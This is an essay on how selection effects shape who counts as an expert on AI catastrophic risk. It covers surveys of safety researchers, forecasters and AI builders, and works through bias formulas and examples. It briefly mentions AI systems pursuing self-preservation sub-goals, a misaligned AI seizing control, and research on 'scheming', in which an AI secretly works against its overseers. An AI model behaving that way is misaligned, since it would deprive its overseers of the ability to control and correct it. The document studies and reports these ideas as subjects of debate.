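# Selection effects on who counts as an expert on AI catastrophic risk

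## Experts, selection and the question of AI catastrophe

Governments, journalists and worried citizens who want to know how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe usually ask experts. The experts disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, so the answer depends heavily on which experts they ask. It also depends on how those experts came to be asked. People may choose a field, take a job, accept an invitation or fill in a questionnaire partly because of what they already think about the danger.

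The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reported one such disagreement. The institute, which runs forecasting studies, brought together 22 people with opposed views. The "concerned" group, all of them specialists in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mainly on short-run political and economic questions. The first figure is more than 160 times the second. (The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap overstates the usual distance between specialists and superforecasters. Still, both groups had a serious claim to be heard, and they were answering the same question.)

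One could count past aircraft accidents to see which group had estimated the risk more accurately. No AI system has ever killed a large share of humanity, so there are no past cases to compare with the estimates, and nobody would be left to check them after an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that governments should use such estimates at all, but they acknowledge that concrete evidence may arrive too late to help.

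Forecasters who lack direct precedents often turn to a reference class, a set of similar past events. Freitas-Groff (2023) used this method to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) causes human extinction by 2070. His starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. Choosing among these classes requires judging which comparison is apt, and much of the experts' original disagreement is about that judgment.

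The same problem appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which participants take a survey in repeated rounds and learn how the group answered. Its 272 experts mostly agreed that typical harms would be substantial, but disagreed about how likely catastrophic ones were. They disagreed more about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and for which they had no precedents, than about cybercrime, for which they did.

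Waiting doesn't help much either, since a forecast for 2100 can't be checked until then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Every month they put both short-run and long-run questions to a standing panel of 339 experts, so that people can later give more credence to those who did well on the short-run ones. But skill at short-run questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Until the outcomes are known, readers have to judge the forecasters instead.

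### What the terms cover

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at more than one in ten people worldwide dying within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave such an event a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

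An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as disempowerment. Neither "catastrophe" nor "existential catastrophe" covers every case of the other. An engineered plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential catastrophe, because people could recover. A world in which machines permanently held all the power would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

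Definitions also vary between studies. The adversarial collaboration counted an "unrecoverable collapse", such as a population that stays below one million for at least a million years, alongside extinction. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording can change the answer considerably. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave a probability of at most 1 in 6 for extinction, but between 5% and 60% for AGI taking control of the resources that humans now control. Two groups may therefore report very different numbers even if they agree about what will happen.

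An expert pool is the set of people whose judgments are treated as expert opinion, and someone always chooses who is in it. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they approached highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Most earlier surveys of AI experts went to people who had published at leading AI conferences. Both choices are defensible, but each includes people the other leaves out.

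A selection effect is a difference between a group and the wider population that arises from how people came to be in the group. Kestin and Soares (2026) give a clear example in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both of the evening's questionnaires agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll with identical wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The title of the talk very likely explains at least part of the gap, though opinion may also have changed in the years between.

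### Who gets called an expert

Machine-learning researchers know how current AI systems learn, which published results hold up and where the techniques fail, but many have had little reason to read the literature on AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about their familiarity with ideas from both sides of the debate. Among the academics, 70% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

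Safety researchers, who work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI, did know such ideas. They were somewhat less familiar with the harder parts of ordinary machine learning. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, so the evidence for this half of the comparison is limited. Still, one would expect this result, because people learn what their work requires.

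AI builders develop AI systems or lead the organisations that do. They are likely to see capabilities, test results and plans well before outsiders, and they have a stake in the product. Their jobs are not a reliable guide to their opinions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25% (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). That is higher than the median estimate of many panels of people who don't build AI.

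Superforecasters have a different claim to expertise. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They are practised at starting from base rates and noticing how often dramatic predictions fail. Scholars of risk study nuclear war, pandemics and the collapse of societies, and have some idea of what it would physically take to kill a tenth of humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it credited both superforecasters and specialists with "distinctive claims to knowledge". The phrase is fair, because a track record on elections and a decade spent on the subject are evidence of different kinds of good judgment.

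Economists and policy researchers have relevant expertise because a powerful technology does its good or harm through institutions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that people tend to run together: how capable AI will become, what that will do to the economy, and what governments should do about it. Computer scientists work mainly on the first and economists on the second, while a good answer to the third depends on both. Estimating the risk of catastrophe similarly requires judging whether very capable systems will arrive, whether they (or the people using them) would do something terrible, whether anyone could stop it, and whether the damage would reach the threshold for a catastrophe. No profession studies all of these questions, so every expert's estimate relies partly on judgments outside their field.

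Membership in one of these groups does not always predict a person's opinion. On the pace and social effects of AI, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. Karger and colleagues likewise found far more disagreement within groups than between them on economic effects. The groups appear to differ more on catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI, whereas leaders of the AI safety field, polled in February 2026, gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. The exact ratio is unreliable because the questions and dates differ, but those differences would need to have a large effect to explain the whole gap.

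### Why a pool and a view go together

If safety researchers do give higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe than other computer scientists, self-selection may explain the difference. People who already think AI could kill everybody have a strong reason to work on preventing it, which people who think the idea is silly lack.

Or the job may have come before the worry. A young engineer with no settled opinion might join a safety group because the problems are interesting, spend five years among worried colleagues, see that worried people edit the papers and award the grants, and end up worried too. This is an influence effect, in which belonging to a group changes a person's views.

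The remaining possibility is that knowledge produced both the alarm and the wish to work on the problem. A person studies the problem closely, learns something that most outsiders haven't, and becomes more alarmed and keener to work on it. The same process could also make someone less alarmed. Another person might study the same systems, conclude that the danger is remote, and take a job building them.

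All of these were present to some degree at the Harvard evening. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was already high before the talk, in the 40–60% range, so the talk cannot have caused the high starting point. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the survey paper, then spoke for about thirteen minutes, and a longer moderated conversation with counterarguments followed. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% range; 29 people had raised their estimates and 6 had lowered them. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-rated experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

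The figures fit two explanations. Newcomers may have learned from good arguments that the experts had already taken into account, or persuasion may have worked best on those least able to resist it. Kestin and Soares themselves mention the possibility of social pressure, although the poll was anonymous.

The distinction matters because the explanations call for different corrections. If self-selection produced the gap, researchers can survey the people who stayed out, or give extra weight to the kinds of people who are scarce in the sample. Reweighting does not correct for influence, because a member whose estimate rose after joining still reports the higher figure. Measuring influence requires the same people's estimates from before and after they joined. Analysts should also be wary of counting fifty close colleagues as fifty separate opinions. If knowledge produced the gap, correcting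 for self-selection or influence does harm, because it dilutes the best-informed answers with worse-informed ones. A better test in that case is to share the knowledge with outsiders and see whether their estimates change too.

None of the explanations shows that the view is false. Vaccines work, even though most vaccine researchers presumably thought well of them before choosing the career and have since worked among like-minded people.

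Self-selection reduces the value of agreement as evidence. If people enter a field only after accepting its central claim, its members will agree whether or not the claim is true, and an outsider learns nothing from their agreement. The share of people who were convinced after examining the argument carefully would be more informative. Calculating it requires counting those who were unconvinced and went to work on something else, but hardly anyone keeps track of them. Optimism among AI builders has the same problem, because the count leaves out people who grew too worried to take the job or stay in it.

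### The arithmetic of participation

For self-selection there is a formula. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives each person in a population some probability $\rho$ of taking part and some value $Y$, which here is that person's estimate of the risk. Then, on average,

$$\text{participants' mean} - \text{population mean} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\rho, Y)}{\bar{\rho}}$$

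where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average probability of taking part. The covariance on top measures how far participation and estimate rise and fall together. It is zero if worried and unworried people are equally likely to take part, and positive if the worried are likelier. The derivation is short. People enter the participants' mean in proportion to their chance of taking part, so that mean is the average of $\rho Y$ divided by $\bar{\rho}$; subtract the plain average of $Y$ and the right-hand side is what remains. (Strictly it is an approximation, because the number of people who take part varies by chance, but in a large population the error is tiny.)

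In a hypothetical population of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%, so the mean estimate is 4.8%. If all of them are sent a questionnaire, and 30% of the worried group and 10% of the rest respond, the survey collects 60 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 1%. The mean of those answers is about 9.1%, nearly double the population mean.

The formula gives the same result. The average response rate is 0.14 and the average of $\rho Y$ is 1.28 percentage points. The covariance is therefore 1.28 − 0.14 × 4.8 = 0.608, and dividing by 0.14 gives a bias of about 4.3 points.

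The median is still 1% among the 140 who answered, the same as among the full 1,000, because most of the 140 are unworried. It stays there only while the unworried are the majority. If the worried group's response rate rose from 30% to anything above 40%, that group would supply more than 80 answers and become the majority, and the median would jump from 1% to 20%.

A low response rate alone does not cause bias. If both rates were halved, to 15% and 5%, the respondents' mean would still be 9.1%, and if everyone responded at a rate of 14%, the expected bias would be zero. A larger sample does not remove the bias either. Surveying ten times as many researchers at the same response rates would make the estimate more precise but leave the expected bias unchanged. Bethlehem gives the example of a Dutch online questionnaire, open to anyone, which about 170,000 people completed in 2006. He calculated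 that its bias could, in the worst case, be 13 times that of an ordinary official survey with a random sample and a 70% response rate.

The covariance is the hard part to know because it depends on the opinions of people who did not answer. Even a survey's title can change it. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers presented a survey to some people as being about birds and birdwatching, and to others as being about the design of shopping malls. The shopping-mall version had a response rate about 14 percentage points higher. But among people who received a two-dollar incentive, the share of respondents who said they watched birds was about 8 points higher under the birdwatching title. Murphy and colleagues point to at least one sign of a similar effect in AI, a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which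 experts on theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's negative effects.

The formula also applies when taking part means entering a profession, appearing on an organiser's list or accepting a seat on a panel. People in the final tally have usually passed through several of these filters, and the effects multiply. Two filters that each favour worried people by a factor of about 1.7 produce the same threefold difference as the single questionnaire above, though neither would look alarming by itself. The effects can also cancel, if the people keenest to answer are the ones organisers are least likely to invite.

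The formula has two limits, both related to the rival explanations. It treats each person's estimate as fixed, so it can't account for influence, where joining changes the estimate. It also measures bias as distance from the population's average opinion, not from the truth. The lopsided sample's 9.1% would be closer to the truth than the population's 4.8% if the real risk were 15%, but further from it if the real risk were 1%.

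## Why people worried about AI tend to become safety researchers

AI safety is a small field, and most of the people in it are new. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), it had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research. Even if nobody left in between, nearly two-thirds of the 2025 workforce had joined within three years. The views common in the field therefore depend heavily on who has been joining it.

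A future AI safety researcher hears the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, reads more, gets to know people who take the argument seriously, trains, finds a job or a grant, and stays in the field. People drop out at every step for many reasons, and those who leave because they are unconvinced rarely write down why.

### From hearing the argument to making a career of it

Many people who could do safety research decide against it almost as soon as they hear the case for it. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates discussed the arguments with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that the interviewees disagreed about whether the arguments were valid. Some doubters expected ordinary testing to catch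 any problem before release. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment (preventing misalignment), 13 were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

Few of the researchers who were uninterested in safety work gave an argument against the risk as their reason. They had other research priorities, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or thought people closer to the frontier should handle it. A computer-vision specialist may think the danger is real but leave the work to others, so staying out of the field is only a rough sign of disbelief.

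Gates found in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that believing AGI would ever arrive was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it, and 22% of the interviewees thought it never would. People who had heard of AI safety before the interview were also slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. The earlier exposure may have persuaded them, or people who find such ideas agreeable may be more likely to come across them.

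Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of participants in a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Few people keep studying a danger they don't believe in, which is sensible from their point of view. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 doubters within effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of its main concerns. About 60% of them had spent 50 hours or less on the subject in their lives, including conversations and podcasts. A safety researcher spends that long on it in a week or two. Some of the doubters had well-reasoned objections. Others relied on points that Trötzmüller thought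 had already been refuted, but they had never come across the refutations and had "stopped thinking about it".

People who keep reading about AI risk tend to meet others who have read the same things. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) sketches a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. It says many people take roughly this path. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a summary of that study, describes the community's close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of both influence and potential "epistemic monoculture", where everyone starts from the same assumptions.

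Some people leave at this point because they dislike the other people involved. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees said the community looked like a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and whose essays drew many of today's researchers into the field. Someone with that impression probably won't come to a second meeting, even if the arguments are good.

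Training programmes have kept better records. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a course that received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Of those 342, 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 did. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted such a career, and 20 had not. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course.

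About four in five of the new entrants had chosen their direction before the first class. This is good evidence of self-selection, though a career plan doesn't show how high someone thought the risk was, and some of the 85 may have become more worried during the course. The other 219 people went elsewhere or never started full-time work in the field. BlueDot's analysis explains how the entrants entered the field, but nobody interviewed the 219 about whether they had found the case for AI risk weak.

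Participation in a later round fell during the course. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a final project. Lack of time explains some of this decline, and Jones suspects that adding a week of classes contributed. But Jones also lists motivation among the course's aims, and describes participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common failure. A teacher might mistake someone who understood the case but found it unconvincing for one of these participants.

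Sceptics could apply for the jobs and grants that come next, but these are plainly meant for people already worried about AI. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, tells applicants that it considers reducing risks from powerful AI "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". BlueDot Impact now runs in-person programmes for people who have already decided to work on AI safety, and offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to those who want to leave another job to do so.

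Personal ties also matter. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that hiring someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. This preference has nothing to do with anyone's estimate of the risk, but people usually become known in the field by attending its events and writing on its forums, so familiar applicants have already come through the earlier steps. The same article describes a tight circle of donors with links to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

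As AI safety research becomes more popular, worry about AI may be becoming a weaker predictor of who joins the field. Applications to MATS, a research fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Most worried applicants are therefore rejected, while some of those admitted may have applied mainly because the problems are interesting and the fellowship pays. Researchers who joined in 2010, when the subject was fringe, were more likely to have been drawn by alarm than those who joined in 2025.

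Most people who enter AI safety research stay in it. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows over four years, work directly in AI safety or security. Some of the rest may have concluded that the danger was exaggerated, but the figure doesn't distinguish them from people who left for a higher salary. Critics sometimes say that safety researchers have a financial motive to keep the risk sounding high. The usual reply is that many of them could earn more doing something else. That is a good answer about why they entered the field but a weaker one about why they stay, because by then their reputations and friendships may depend on the subject.

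### Objections that never get developed

Self-selection also affects what outsiders read. A civil servant who has never met a safety researcher may still form a view from books and papers that safety researchers wrote, while the people who could have written the best replies are working on something else. This selection of arguments would bias even a panel drawn at random from the whole population, if its members prepared by reading what was available.

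Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made this case in 2023, crediting the idea to Philip Trammell. He argued that a small and intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for AI risk, and that no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against it. Sempere still put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10%, and was arguing against people who put it at 70% or 80%.

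He quoted another Samotsvety forecaster, who compared the situation with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so its arguments will often look stronger than they are, even to a fair-minded reader. Academic philosophy of religion also tends to attract believers. Somebody whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance must be below one in a million will probably not spend a career arguing against the rest of the field. If an advocate challenged them, their objections would be poorly developed and the advocate would have good answers. The same objections might hold up much better after several years of work.

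The forecaster accepted that the favoured side may still be right, just as defenders of evolution were right when they built up a stock of ready answers to creationists.

Sempere noticed a related pattern in how advocates describe their successes. Some say that every newcomer raises a different objection, and that they can win each person over by answering it. This would be likely if all the objections were bad, but also if a well-practised debater were meeting a series of beginners who had not heard one another's points.

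A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten good arguments for thinking the risk is high and ten equally good ones for thinking it is low, and each should change a reader's odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at 5% and learns all twenty should end at 5%, since the arguments cancel. But if advocates have found eight of their ten and critics only three, the reader sees five more arguments for high risk than against it. That multiplies the reader's odds by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and raises their estimate from 5% to 29%, even though every argument they checked was sound.

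Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at MIRI, thought the effect was much smaller. He replied that every claim passes through some filter, and that when people have debated a question for decades, a reader usually just needs a few more minutes to find the other side's best points. He agreed that critics had often made only a shallow effort, enough to win an argument at the office. But he thought people had searched for arguments long enough that an imbalance in effort mattered much less, because the thousandth argument is rarely as important as the tenth. In the example above, if advocates had found all ten of their arguments and critics nine, the reader would end at about 7%, which is hardly worth worrying about.

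Bensinger also objected to treating a large output of arguments as a sign of bias. He argued that a person who sincerely thinks the risk is high will write more about why it is high, and if that counted against the conclusion, nobody could argue for it. He pointed to a list he had published of reasons for worrying less. He also cited MIRI's history as a counterexample to the idea that only worried people get involved, since it began as an attempt to speed up AGI and its founder became alarmed later. Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence, and that medieval theologians could all be honest and still produce many proofs of God's existence and very few disproofs.

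People who care about AI risk do sometimes collect the arguments against it, which counts in Bensinger's favour. For AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, researchers sought out people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI and recorded their reasons. They spoke to Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. However, Christiano, Shah and Gleave were themselves safety researchers. The forecaster whom Sempere quoted had remarked that calling Shah a sceptic showed how far the discussion had moved from ordinary educated opinion.

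Trötzmüller searched more widely, but he had to advertise for sceptics and draw out their objections in conversation. He found only a few of the objections convincing and did not meaningfully change his mind. This result is hard to interpret because the objections may be weak, or they may be strong but underdeveloped, having had 30 hours of thought instead of 3,000.

Bensinger's advice to judge the arguments directly works well for catching bad arguments, but it can't reveal missing ones. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, reports that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations, so more searching won't find them.

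His point about diminishing returns is stronger, but it assumes that the subject stays the same. Sempere noted that many early arguments imagined AI designs quite unlike the neural networks that later succeeded, and that it was unclear which of the old concerns still applied. When the technology changes, both sides have to look for arguments again, and the side with more full-time staff will find them first.

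Sempere's case would be most troubling if able, well-informed people were the ones rejecting the arguments for AI risk, but Gates found no sign of that among the 97 interviewees. Those at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The headcount of 1,100 also exaggerates the imbalance, because most of those people test models, write policy or build tools, and few work mainly on new arguments that AI is dangerous.

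Experiments have partly replaced arguments, but they have a version of the same problem. Transformer quotes researchers who studied the literature on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers. They found that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of it, and warned of a repeat of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the apes' behaviour. Still, a flawed experiment is easier to deal with than a missing argument, because a sceptic can rerun the experiment or design a better one.

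### What an entry threshold does to the average

The effect of selecting people is easier to calculate. Suppose that everyone qualified to do safety research has already estimated the risk, that only those who put it above 10% enter the field, and that nobody changes their mind afterwards.

Small probabilities bunch together near zero, so we use log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, to spread them out. We assume the log-odds in the population follow a normal curve with mean $\mu = -3$, a probability of about 4.7%, and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. A probability of 10% has log-odds of $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.20$, which is 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. About 21% of the population lies above that point and enters.

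The average log-odds of the entrants follows from the standard formula for the upper part of a normal curve,

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)} \approx -3 + \frac{0.289}{0.211} \approx -1.63,$$

where $z = 0.80$, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below it. Log-odds of −1.63 correspond to a probability of about 16%. The same calculation for the people who stayed out gives about 3.3%.

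In this example, the specialists are almost five times as worried as everyone else, although neither learning nor their colleagues' influence changed their views. An outsider comparing the two groups could easily assume that one of these had. The specialists' 16% adds no information to the population's 4.7%.

### What safety researchers report

Real safety researchers give higher figures than that. The median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 comes from leaders of the field who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their mean was 34%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so some of the estimated risk comes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics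 and other threats besides AI.

The organisers cautioned that the respondents were a self-selected group of people working on existential risk, and that the sample probably leaned towards those who had already decided the risks deserved their attention. They also said that publishing only the answers of people who consented added further bias.

Self-selection alone could produce numbers close to the survey's if people become gradually more likely to enter the field as their estimate of the risk rises. Suppose that, in the invented population above, each doubling of the odds a person gives to catastrophe makes them 3.7 times as likely to enter. As long as only a small fraction of the population enters, the entrants' log-odds form a normal curve of the same width as the population's, centred on 25% instead of 4.7%. (Multiplying a normal curve by $e^{kx}$ moves its mean up by $k\sigma^2$; here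 $k$ is 1.9, and $2^{1.9}$ is about 3.7.) The middle half of the entrants would run from about 15% to 40%, not far from the 14% to 50% in the survey. A sharp threshold could not produce the survey's numbers from this population, because it would have to be about 19% to give a median of 25%, and about a quarter of the respondents gave 14% or less.

The match is suggestive, but it proves little. The factor of 3.7 is the one that gives the right median, and the starting population is imaginary. If people had entered with lower estimates and become more worried on the job, the survey could have looked the same.

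After the organisers published the results, people in the field argued about whom the survey represented. One critic said the invitations favoured a cluster of views around effective altruism and its main office hubs, and that this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also complained that attendees had received memos by prominent members of the cluster before the poll. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would select for people with such views, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

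Another commenter named five camps that the cluster did not describe well: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around the AI company Anthropic. One attendee guessed that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. A broader guest list could have moved the median in either direction, since more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised it and more academics would probably have lowered it.

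Two surveys published in 2021 show how much risk estimates can depend on the mix of camps among respondents. Bensinger surveyed 44 people at organisations that included MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes. They gave a median probability of 30%, and a mean of 40%, that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The other survey had 75 respondents from a wider set of organisations, and its median was 10% and its mean 23%. These estimates were lower even though the survey asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, which should have produced higher numbers.

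MIRI employees account for part of the difference. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and those five gave a mean answer of 80%, compared with about 21% among respondents from OpenAI. In the other survey, only 1 of 43 worked at MIRI. But removing the five MIRI answers would lower Bensinger's mean only from 40% to about 35%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

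The people who ran the surveys suggested several ways the results could have been skewed. Bensinger was known to think the risk was high, and a forum discussion beforehand may have attracted people who agreed or given others a number to start from. The other survey offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. One person who took it recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when he expected colleagues he respected to answer 10%. He gave 65% anyway, but his unease suggests that social pressure inside the field doesn't always push estimates up.

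Safety researchers also disagree about what they are worried about. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions. The interviewer had expected less dissent. The mistakes respondents saw in their own field included insularity and too little independent thought. However, the sample lacked people at both ends of the range of opinion, because the interviewer approached only people who were already at least somewhat convinced that AI posed an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available.

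### Forecasters who change careers

If worried people move into safety research, they also leave their previous fields. A professional forecaster who becomes convinced that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone may well decide to work on the problem full-time. The remaining forecasters will then be less worried on average than the group was before, even though none of them has changed their mind. Such departures could partly explain why superforecasters give low estimates of the risk, just as the arrival of worried people partly explains why safety researchers give high ones.

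In the threshold example, when everyone above 10% leaves, the average of those who remain falls from 4.7% to 3.3%. This fall of about 30% is much smaller than the rise in the other group, because only a minority leave. The resulting gap is also far smaller than the 160-fold gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

The number of forecasters who have made this move is unknown. Many wouldn't need to, because forecasting AI is already part of the safety community's work, and Ahmed and colleagues treat it as one of the community's four core activities. A worried forecaster can keep forecasting but switch to questions about AI. An organiser who recruits people for their record on elections and wars may still miss that person, whose recent forecasts are all about AI.

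## Why people who build AI may be more optimistic than average

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. People who build AI may therefore estimate the risk as lower than equally well-informed people who don't, just as safety researchers may estimate it as higher.

Selection could make people who build AI more optimistic than average in three ways, even if the work makes no one more optimistic. Engineers choose projects they expect to go well, companies hire and promote people who believe in the project, and employees who grow worried resign.

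Money and status can also make AI builders more optimistic by changing their minds. An engineer who holds most of her savings in company shares may find arguments that AI is safe more convincing than she would have as an outsider. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It is an influence effect rather than a selection effect, because the same person's estimate of the risk falls after she joins.

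### Choosing what one has overestimated

People can become too optimistic about their own projects without any wishful thinking. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considered people who each choose, from several actions, the one they think is most likely to succeed. They start with different beliefs, so each of them overrates some actions and underrates others. People are more likely to choose an action they have overrated than one they have underrated, because overrating an action makes it more likely to look like the best one.

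Suppose an engineer is comparing five research projects that all have the same chance of success. Her estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, her estimate for the project that looks best will be about 12 points too high. The excess would be about 6 points with two projects and about 15 with ten.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a set of four studies of students and managers, found behaviour that fits this account. Participants were overoptimistic about the options they chose, especially when there were many options, when the options were close in value, and when their values were very uncertain. The account also predicts that people overestimate an option before they choose it, whereas a wish to justify the decision would raise their estimate afterwards.

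A person who understood the problem could correct for it by lowering their estimate of whichever option looked best. The participants behaved as if they didn't know they needed to. An AI researcher choosing between employers might make the same mistake, and her error could be large because AI's long-run effects are uncertain.

However, the theory is about whether the chosen project will succeed. A founder who overrates her company's chance of building a very capable system doesn't necessarily underrate the chance that the system kills people. She may even overrate it, because a system is unlikely to take over the world unless it is very capable.

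### A market with too many entrants

Choosing a project often means competing with other people who chose it for the same reason. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), using a game in which participants decided at the same time whether to enter a market. Each participant started a round with $10 and knew whether the market could hold two, four, six or eight firms. Those who stayed out kept their $10. Entrants who ranked high enough to fit in the market shared $50, with higher ranks getting more ($33 and $17 in a market for two), and every other entrant lost $10. As a group, entrants broke even when there were five more of them than the market could hold, and lost money when there were more.

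In 12 rounds, chance determined the ranks. In the other 12, ranks depended on how well people did at puzzles or in a quiz on sports and current events, and nobody learned their rank until the end. More people entered when the ranks depended on skill. Entry was highest in the sessions where the invitation had told volunteers that their pay would depend on skill. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had also come because they thought they were good at such tasks, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. Participants also forecast how many people would enter each round, and their forecasts suggested that the main cause was overconfidence rather than underestimating the number of competitors.

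The founder of an AI company could make a similar mistake. She may believe her team is unusually careful and overlook that rival founders went into the business believing the same about theirs.

However, the experiment has not replicated well. Six of its eight sessions consisted entirely of men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated it with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often than other participants, mainly because the women among them stayed out more. This was sensible, because those women did worse than the men on the quiz. A second experiment, which used addition problems instead, found no effect of self-selection and no difference between men and women.

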